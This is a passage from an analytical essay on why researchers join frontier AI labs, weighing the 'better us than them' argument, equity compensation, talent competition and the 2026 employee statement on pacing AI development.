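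Competition shaped the OpenAI founders' decisions almost immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and he suggested raising everyone's pay. Two months later Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people and work urgently. The founders had started OpenAI because they feared DeepMind's progress, and they were now treating that progress as a reason to speed up. The argument's last premise also depends on DeepMind speeding up in response, and the emails don't show whether it did.

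The founders were also uncertain about what a careful lab should do. They had said that wide access to AI would help prevent any one group from controlling it. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI.

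By 2017 the founders no longer fully trusted one another. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded Musk of his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship. They told him it was therefore a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator himself. They also told Altman they had been unable to fully trust his judgement. When a group's leaders have these doubts about each other, it is hard for them to know that their group will be more careful than another.

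### Anthropic's reasons for existing

Anthropic's founding team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on the most capable models as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods might work only on large models. If future models were very dangerous, researchers would also need large models to produce convincing evidence of it. The company concluded that an organisation had to be able to work with such models and put safety first.

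This reasoning relies on Anthropic having influence through its research, so the company has to stay near the frontier but doesn't have to build AGI first. Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could also hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and said this was why it generally didn't publish its capabilities research. After training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and released it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay may have kept Anthropic from launching a chatbot before ChatGPT, so it is some evidence that the company took its effect on the race seriously.

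Anthropic now argues more directly that it is better for it to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls building a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". According to Business Today's (2026) summary, the rest of the argument is that safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier and not cede ground to less cautious rivals.

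The constitution makes the bet conditional on powerful AI coming anyway. Dario Amodei was less conditional in an essay the same month. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is entering a "both turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage.

In later essays, Amodei broadened the group of rivals and changed what it means to beat them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Because the rivals here include governments as well as companies, a researcher might accept the argument even while thinking that every American lab was equally careful.

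In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the simplest form of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", by which he said he means that a careful company can succeed commercially and so lead others to copy its practices, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He claimed that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, which is the comparison the better-us argument depends on. But he also acknowledged a "real tension", because a leading company has more power to improve others' practices, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

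Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that a pause is infeasible belongs to the argument that someone will build it anyway. If a pause became feasible, he would still want AI's benefits and believe that his company could build it safely. His case for building AI therefore depends less on inevitability than the case of someone who would gladly stop if everybody else did.

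### A worked example

To see how the premises combine, suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rival's AGI would carry a 10% chance of disaster and a careful lab's would carry 8%. If the careful lab has a 20% chance of building AGI first and the rival has an 80% chance, the overall risk is 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 10% = 9.6%.

A group of talented researchers joins the careful lab and raises its chance of being first by five percentage points, to 25%. The risk falls from 9.6% to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5%. But suppose the rival responds by working faster, the careful lab has to keep up, and the haste adds 0.2 points to the risk from either lab's system. The overall risk becomes 0.25 × 8.2 + 0.75 × 10.2 = 9.7%, which is higher than before the researchers joined the careful lab.

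In general,

change in risk = *s* − *q* × (*R* − *C*) − *i*

where *s* is the risk that faster competition adds, *q* is the increase in the careful lab's chance of being first, *R* and *C* are the risks from the rival's system and the careful lab's, and *i* is any reduction in risk that the careful lab achieves by influencing everybody else. A negative result means that joining helps. In every row of the table, the careful lab becomes five points likelier to be first.

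| Situation | Safety gap (*R* − *C*) | Added by competition (*s*) | Removed by influence (*i*) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition has no effect | 2 points | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Competition adds risk | 2 points | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| The careful lab is much safer | 6 points | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| The lab is wrong about being safer | 0 points | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| The lab also influences others | 2 points | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

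Even a difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 8 million expected deaths if the disaster would kill all 8 billion people.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and small changes in them reverse the answer. To be confident that joining helps, a researcher must be confident about whether AGI is coming, how large the safety gap is, and how rivals will react. A single employee's effects are much smaller, but this doesn't settle whether joining helps. If one person contributes a hundredth of the group's effect on both safety and competition, the net effect is a hundredth as large and in the same direction.

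The example also assumes that only the first system matters, which may be false. If the rival finishes its own AGI six months after the careful lab, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.92 × 0.90), or about 17%, regardless of who came first. Without the careful lab, it would be 10%.

Building AGI first helps only if it changes what happens afterwards. A careful lab's AGI might, for example, protect people from a careless lab's. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But if attack turns out to be much easier than defence, each additional AGI adds to the danger, even if its maker has good intentions.

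### Every lab thinks it is the careful one

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. The same kind of argument has helped turn one serious contender into several, and each new company gave the others another rival to worry about.

For the argument to work, a lab only has to be more careful than the rival it would displace. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken, but every lab except the least careful can truthfully claim to be more careful than some rival. This makes the safety premise easy to satisfy and easy to misuse. The second-least careful lab would reduce risk if it took its chance of winning from the least careful, but increase risk if it took that chance from the most careful. Employees usually can't know which rival their lab is displacing.

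Being more careful does not make a lab safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei thinks the right choices could make these risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

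Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more pessimistic about what any careful lab can achieve. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which a lab that stays in the race doesn't have. If he is right, even a very conscientious lab might reduce a 10% risk only to 9.5%, and almost any increase in competition would outweigh that reduction.

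Outsiders could make the safety premise easier to check. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. If several labs accepted such evaluators, they could compare how the labs behave under pressure. Currently, employees mostly compare what they see at their own lab with what they hear about the others.

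### Belief that makes itself true

Suppose each of five labs would slow down if it expected the other four to do so. If each expects the others to carry on, none slows down, and the prediction comes true even though all five would have preferred a slower race.

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, rejects the idea that the course of AI is fixed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable, and that the current race reflects choices about markets and law. Karpf also notes that the company now arguing for a slower pace is winning the race. Lifland disputes Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

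But Lifland accepts a version of the better-us argument if negotiations fail and China's government seems determined to race regardless. In that case, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The belief that someone will build it anyway can be self-fulfilling among companies under one government and still be true of a foreign rival. Even then, the rival might be racing because it expects the United States to race.

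How much the belief contributes to the outcome depends on who holds it. A junior engineer who thinks a slowdown is hopeless changes very little, but when the head of a leading lab tells governments that a pause is infeasible, they may not try to arrange one. Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's January essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Amodei for affirming his commitment to racing and saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. By September, however, Amodei was proposing that companies and governments coordinate to limit the pace.

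He still thought powerful AI was coming, but he had come to think that its pace was negotiable, as the lab employees who support a coordinated slowdown presumably do. Surveys that cover only whether AGI is inevitable don't capture views about its pace, which matter more for policy. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable might still have good reason to want it to arrive ten years later.

### A convenient conclusion

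Researchers who accept the better-us argument conclude that they ought to do work that is also interesting, prestigious and extremely well paid. People tend to examine welcome conclusions like this less carefully than unwelcome ones. Geoffrey Hinton recognised this when he described the thought that somebody else would have done his work as the "normal excuse". In his May 2015 email to Musk, Altman made the moral argument and also raised the prospect of start-up pay for the staff.

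Accepting the argument is weak evidence about a person's motives, because it would be just as useful to someone who joined a lab for the money or the research problems as to someone who joined to reduce risk. Both might be unable to tell which motive led them to join. The argument can still be sound even if it is convenient.

Cases where the argument requires a sacrifice are more informative. People who sincerely accept the argument should turn down better-paid work at labs they consider less careful, and should leave their own lab if it stops being more careful than the rest. An online critic of Anthropic says that dozens of its capabilities researchers would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This would be good evidence of sincerity, but the critic gives no source. But people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta almost as often as to Anthropic. Few observers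 would consider those two companies equally cautious, so many of the leavers probably chose for other reasons.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This promise would be easier to assess if the company said in advance which results would convince it, because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to think the next problem is solvable.

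### Influence over policy and safety practice

Defenders of the better-us argument can accept much of this criticism and still point to influence (*i* in the formula above). A careful lab that makes every other lab slightly safer could do good even if its own system is only slightly safer than theirs and it never finishes first.

Governments may take warnings about AI more seriously when they come from a company that builds it. Amodei says that Anthropic has advocated transparency laws, controls on chip exports and the collection of data on AI's effects on work, but concedes that these measures are not enough. In his view, people began to change their minds when the evidence of AI's power and risks became undeniable. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious cybersecurity dangers. A lab far behind the frontier could not have provided that evidence.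 But the model was also an advance in capabilities, so building it counts as both a benefit and a harm of working at the frontier. Critics also accuse Anthropic of having lobbied against strong regulation. If they are right, some of its influence has increased risk.

Amodei says that safety practices spread between AI companies through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because labs compete so hard for staff. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether the labs that lost the most recruits to Anthropic were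 the first to adopt a given safeguard.

A careful lab might also give up some speed when its rivals would not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October share filing as a sign that it would not slow down alone. He understood its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reported its warning that it would lose to rivals if that plan failed. But a month later Anthropic did act alone. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

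The delay is evidence against the view that competition leaves a careful lab no choice. It is weaker evidence that the lab's participation lowers risk overall, because a lab that had never joined the race would not have needed to slow down.

The case for influence also depends on how close to the front a lab must be to have it. Amodei says the Race to the Top works to some extent, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If a lab a few months behind kept most of its influence over governments, recruits and rivals, it could gain much of the benefit while adding less to the pressure on other labs. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when it held back the first Claude. If influence drops sharply for labs behind the leader, every lab that accepts the better-us argument has a reason to try to be first.

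## Money and the fear of losing out

Money can be a reason to join a lab, to stay, to keep quiet about its faults, or to want it to move faster. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. An employee who stays only to collect all their shares, for example, might privately hope for a moratorium.

### How labs pay

Frontier researchers receive a salary, sometimes a bonus, and equity, which can be worth far more than the other two. The equity is usually either stock options or restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Both normally vest over several years, so employees earn them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave.

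Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy some of their shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes one such plan from February. Anthropic listed on the stock market that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An employee who sold at the February valuation would have missed most of a roughly fourfold rise, though the rise per share would be somewhat smaller if the company issued new shares in between.

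At the listing price, the shares behind Anthropic's employee options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. EconoTimes calculated this from the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion tied to stock units. The average overstates what employees can spend, because option holders still have to pay a fixed price for their shares and everyone owes tax. It also hides large differences between early and recent hires. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders were worth $100 million or more.

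OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. Anthropic's staff costs exceed $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). These averages cover all employees, so they probably understate the pay of the most sought-after researchers.

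### Joining before the price goes up

Equity rewards people who join early. The Information reported that OpenAI once promised recruits between $5 million and $10 million a year, mostly in stock, if they joined before a share sale closed. After that, the company would price new awards at a higher valuation, which left less room for them to grow. Suppose a lab gives one recruit $1 million of stock at a valuation of $350 billion and another $1 million at $1.5 trillion. If the lab reaches $3 trillion without issuing more shares, the first award is worth $8.6 million and the second $2 million.

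Some researchers have another reason to hurry. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that they see limited time left to earn a premium for their expertise, because the AI they are helping to develop may eventually do more of the work of building new models.

One applicant told Axios that an Anthropic interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its offers, which may put off people who want to bargain for the highest pay. But some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching and practice interviews. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that this makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000.

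### The "permanent underclass"

Jasmine Sun found a more anxious form of this motive among young workers who fear ending up in the "permanent underclass". In that scenario, owners of capital keep getting richer by renting machines, and everyone else stays where they are. Sun told Truex that people in their twenties often say they have to take a particular job to escape it. Many software engineers once earned six-figure salaries at 22, but layoffs and AI have since made them feel much less secure.

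She told 80,000 Hours that many independent writers and policy advocates in her own community had also left for AI labs. She thinks an ordinary liking for money doesn't fully explain why so many moved. People in AI keep telling one another that anyone without equity in a frontier company will have no economic leverage later, and that their children will suffer for it.

Sun also describes the phrase as, in many ways, "an edgy joke", though the vast majority of people she knows in AI expect it to increase inequality. Her conversations are reasonable evidence that the fear influences some people's choice of job, but very weak evidence of how common it is.

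Sun's friend said that about half of a doctoral cohort at Berkeley left early for AI labs. This is even weaker evidence of fear, because it is second-hand and, in Sun's retelling, the friend doesn't say why the students left. Some may have feared falling into the underclass, while others may have wanted a good salary or access to the labs' computers.

Wealth doesn't always remove the fear. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich tech workers, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity ask surprisingly often what would happen if their lucrative careers changed. This counts against Hayden Field's view that top researchers are too rich for money to matter, although people who consult a financial adviser are probably more worried about money than their colleagues.

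Fear of falling into the underclass is a good reason to join a lab, but it is not a good reason to want AI to advance quickly. Equity in a lab works rather like insurance. If progress is slow, an engineer keeps a well-paid career, and if it is fast, the engineer's wages may fall but the shares should rise. The shares make fast progress easier to bear without making it desirable, and a recruit whose shares have not yet vested might prefer it to come later.

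### Meta's bidding in 2025

In mid-2025, Meta suddenly drove up pay for frontier researchers. This was close to a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that changes one part of their situation and lets observers see how they respond. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, estimates that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, and Meta needed some of them to catch up with its rivals.

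Meta's job offers reached $300 million over four years, with signing bonuses of $100 million, according to eMarketer's summary of Wired's reporting. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for about half of the data company Scale AI. Calcalistech describes Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as the main target of that deal. He became head of Meta's new superintelligence lab.

Some prominent people moved to Meta, including Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini, and Joel Pobar, who worked at Anthropic on running models efficiently. Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, reports that recruits accepted packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Around the same time, the researcher Angela Fan left Meta for OpenAI.

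Others refused or were unsure. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Axios, reported that Meta's "laggard history in generative AI" made some recruits hesitate. They may have wanted to work with the best colleagues, or doubted that Meta's new lab would succeed.

The most famous refusal was of the $1.5 billion offer from Meta that Shibu describes. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned it down, though Meta disputed the description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta a couple of months later, in October 2025. He may have refused at first because he preferred his own company at the time, but clearly not because of a settled objection to working for Meta.

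Sam Altman called Meta's recruitment of his researchers "distasteful" and praised OpenAI's culture of innovation. But OpenAI's managers evidently didn't expect culture alone to keep everyone, because the company also responded with money. According to Calcalistech, it gave research and engineering staff one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars. It also ended a rule that made new employees wait six months before their equity began to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*.

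Meta's bidding for researchers is weak evidence of how much money motivates them, because Meta chose whom to approach and its offers combined money with a new team and a great deal of computing power. Nobody has published a full count of the offers, so the acceptance rate is unknown. If Meta hired 25 people, for example, that would suggest money is very persuasive if it had approached 50, but that most researchers wanted something else if it had approached 500. Several of the prized recruits left Meta soon afterwards, some for OpenAI, so very high pay could bring researchers to a lab without making them want to stay.

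### What a refusal shows

A researcher who turns down $100 million may still care about money, because they may already hold equity that could grow in value.

Suppose a researcher has $30 million of unvested shares, and a rival offers $100 million over the same period. Refusing looks like a sacrifice of $70 million. But if the researcher expects the shares to quadruple, staying is worth $120 million and is the more profitable choice. In general, and ignoring risk, staying pays better if

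*U* × *g* > *O*

where *U* is the present value of the shares that leaving would forfeit, *g* is the factor by which the researcher expects them to grow, and *O* is the offer. Outsiders may learn *O* from a newspaper, but they seldom know *U*, and *g* exists only in the researcher's head. After Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $1.5 trillion in nine months, a *g* of four no longer looks fanciful.

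Researchers keep their vested shares whether or not they accept an outside offer, so those shares don't change how much money they give up by refusing. The shares can still make refusing easier, because a person with $50 million has much less use for another $50 million than a person with none. The most convincing refusals would therefore come from people with little equity who turned down a large offer in favor of a job whose pay was unlikely to grow.

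Accepting an offer doesn't clearly show a researcher's motive either. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public. Fortune (2026) suggested that money might be the simplest explanation, but noted that both men were already very well paid. Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal that brought him back to Google. Google had also probably given both men stock that vested unusually fast, a measure it had introduced to keep people from leaving. They may have wanted much more money, or already been rich enough to choose a lab for other reasons.

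### Who leaves and who stays

In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, according to Zeki figures that Nolan reports. These ratios don't directly measure retention, because a lab can improve its ratio by hiring more. A lab that loses 100 people in a year has a ratio of 2 to 1 if it hires 200 and 10 to 1 if it hires 1,000.

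Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for hiring speed. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, 100 people at the start of 2025 would have become 252 by the end of the year. With 22 arrivals per departure, the staff grows by 21 for each person who leaves, so a net gain of 152 implies about seven departures, or 4% of the average headcount. The same calculation for OpenAI, with growth of 97%, gives about 21 departures for every 100 people at the start, or 14% of the average headcount. The growth rates are averages over several years, so the true figures could be quite different, but Anthropic's advantage in retention doesn't seem to come only from faster hiring.

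The venture capital firm SignalFire measured retention more directly before Meta's bidding began. Its 2025 talent report found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Meta came last even though its staff could sell their vested shares on the stock market, which suggests that pay they could readily turn into cash was not enough to keep people.

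Anthropic's lead in retention has several possible causes. Fortune (2025) mentioned the company's commitment to safety, flexible working, clear career paths and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. Employees also had good reason to expect their shares to rise, and retention figures don't show whether people stayed for that reason or because they believed in the company's mission.

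The listing may offer a better test of how much money matters to researchers. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. These limits differ from vesting, because people who leave generally keep the shares they have already earned. If many researchers resign once their remaining shares vest, money was probably an important reason they stayed, but if those with hundreds of millions in cash keep working, something else must matter to them as well.

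Some researchers seem to have little attachment to any one employer. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). His moves could reflect rising offers, changing projects or quarrels. An executive recruiter told Axios that such moves were partly about money and partly about "some ego about changing the world".

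### Equity as a reason to keep quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he would lose vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and he kept his. He could not have known this when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that he had a stronger motive than money.

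The agreements also suggest that OpenAI expected former employees to keep quiet to protect their equity. Nobody knows how many signed and said nothing. Even without such an agreement, people who can't yet sell their shares have a financial reason not to say anything that might lower the price.

High pay doesn't always keep researchers from speaking out. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers, some of them among the best-paid scientists in the world, are outspoken online and have repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. These researchers can easily find another job, and some may be rich enough not to need one. A junior engineer whose shares are mostly unvested takes a much bigger risk by speaking out.

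### Equity and the pace of the lab

Equity gives an individual researcher little reason to work harder. At the listing price, the average Anthropic employee's $44 million was about 0.003% of the company's value. If a researcher with a stake that size added $15 million to the company's value by working every weekend, their stake would rise by about $440.

Decisions about the whole lab affect an employee's wealth much more than that employee's own extra work does. If a pause lowered the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. Equity therefore gives employees a stronger reason to oppose a slowdown than to work longer hours, provided they expect a slowdown to hurt the shares.

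Delaying development may not always reduce the value of employees' equity. On 30 November 2026, the day Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pretraining delay, the company's shares closed at around $105. They had risen by more than a quarter since the listing, adding about $11.6 million to the average employee's equity. Investors evidently did not regard a short delay as a disaster, though they might react differently to a pause long enough for a rival to take the lead.

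Employees may also have some formal power over the lab's direction. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, people whose wealth depends on the share price could help override a body created partly to resist financial pressure.

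### Brockman's notes and the Anthropic pledge

The private notes of OpenAI's Greg Brockman are a rare record of an AI leader thinking about money. In 2017, while the founders were arguing with Elon Musk over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself in the notes what would get him to $1 billion. The notes became public through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted them selectively, and that Brockman wrote them during a negotiation in which Musk had demanded majority ownership and control.

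Because this note was private, it is good evidence that Brockman cared about becoming rich. OpenAI's reply affects how much weight the remark deserves, but the remark is still evidence. People negotiating over ownership naturally think about what they will own, and one question in private notes can't show whether money mattered more to Brockman than the technology or his distrust of Musk.

Other leaders have forgone money or promised to give it away. As of February 2026, Altman had no equity in OpenAI and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune, although he was already wealthy from other investments. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which came to $112 billion at the listing price.

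Each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion, so a founder who gave away the pledged 80% would still have about $4 billion. Anthropic described the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Until the founders transfer the shares, the pledge is evidence only of their stated motives. They would also keep control after giving the shares away, because a separate share with no claim on profits gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

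The founders' interest in charity seems to predate their wealth. Pollard recounts that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, discussed which causes could do the most good while sharing a car as doctoral students. Anthropic has also promised to match employees' donations, by up to three to one according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At the maximum rate, an employee who gives $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity.

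Planning to give money away doesn't necessarily weaken the financial incentive to advance AI quickly. The value of the founders' pledge rose from nearly $80 billion at the last private valuation before the October filing to $112 billion at the November listing. So an employee who plans to give everything away can want the share price to rise as much as one who plans to spend the money on themselves, and may feel much less guilty about it.

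## What researchers did when a coordinated slowdown was proposed

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of why researchers push capabilities. Researchers who hurry mainly because their rivals do should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone. Those who work for money, out of interest in the problems, or to bring about AI's benefits soon have less reason to welcome it. Researchers had a chance to take sides in July, when employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement about slowing AI down. Over the next four months, some researchers and companies took steps that demanded more of them than signing a statement.

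### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, says that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

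The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. "They don't want a pause," he said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). He said the companies wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. A signature is therefore evidence that someone wants the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would use it.

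Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to Notebookcheck. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, so most of the 1,324 people who had signed by 2 August (Willison, 2026) did so before it was public.

The signatories included many of the people who direct frontier research. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Notebookcheck also lists DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

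akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It contains 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. At least seven give pretraining as part of their job title, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. These are capabilities researchers in the strictest sense.

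OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement after it was published. OpenAI was cautious, saying a slower pace might be needed "at some point in the future". Meta's leaders were divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

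### What share of staff signed

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google/DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Only the Anthropic figure is reasonably reliable, because the company reported a similar headcount of roughly 5,300 two months later. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date or wrong, and OpenAI had only about 4,000 employees in 2025. If it had 7,000 in July, its share would be 5%. The Google figure is the least reliable. Some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but a headcount of about 10,000 is far too small to cover the whole company.

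None of these figures shows what share of capabilities researchers signed. Many signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI give their title only as "member of technical staff", which also covers safety researchers and ordinary engineers. If researchers were much more willing to sign than salespeople, the share of researchers who signed could be several times the company average.

The difference between Anthropic and the others is too large for most of these errors to explain, but it has at least two other explanations. Anthropic has attracted many people who were already worried about AI. Its employees could also see that their chief executive was in favour, while Meta's could see that theirs was hostile.

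The 90% of Anthropic staff who didn't sign the statement didn't necessarily oppose a slowdown. Some may want AI as fast as possible, distrust the government, or think that the United States must stay ahead of China. Others may never have seen the statement, may avoid petitions on principle, or may have found it too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, accused the signatories of understating the danger, and an employee who agreed with him could have refused to sign for that reason.

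Signing the statement doesn't clearly show a researcher's motives either, because people who are eager for AI's benefits can evidently support the option of a slowdown. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed but promised to fight against a permanent pause, and sided with those who want AI to end death and disease. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who also signed, wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

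### Two games

Axios described the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. In the table below, lab A chooses a row and lab B a column. Each cell shows A's ranking of the result, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
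| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have got 3 by both slowing down. Proof that B had slowed down would not help, because A would still prefer to race. A would keep to an agreement only if somebody imposed a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

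The assurance game differs only in that each lab prefers slowing down together to winning a race against a lab that has slowed down.

| Assurance game | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

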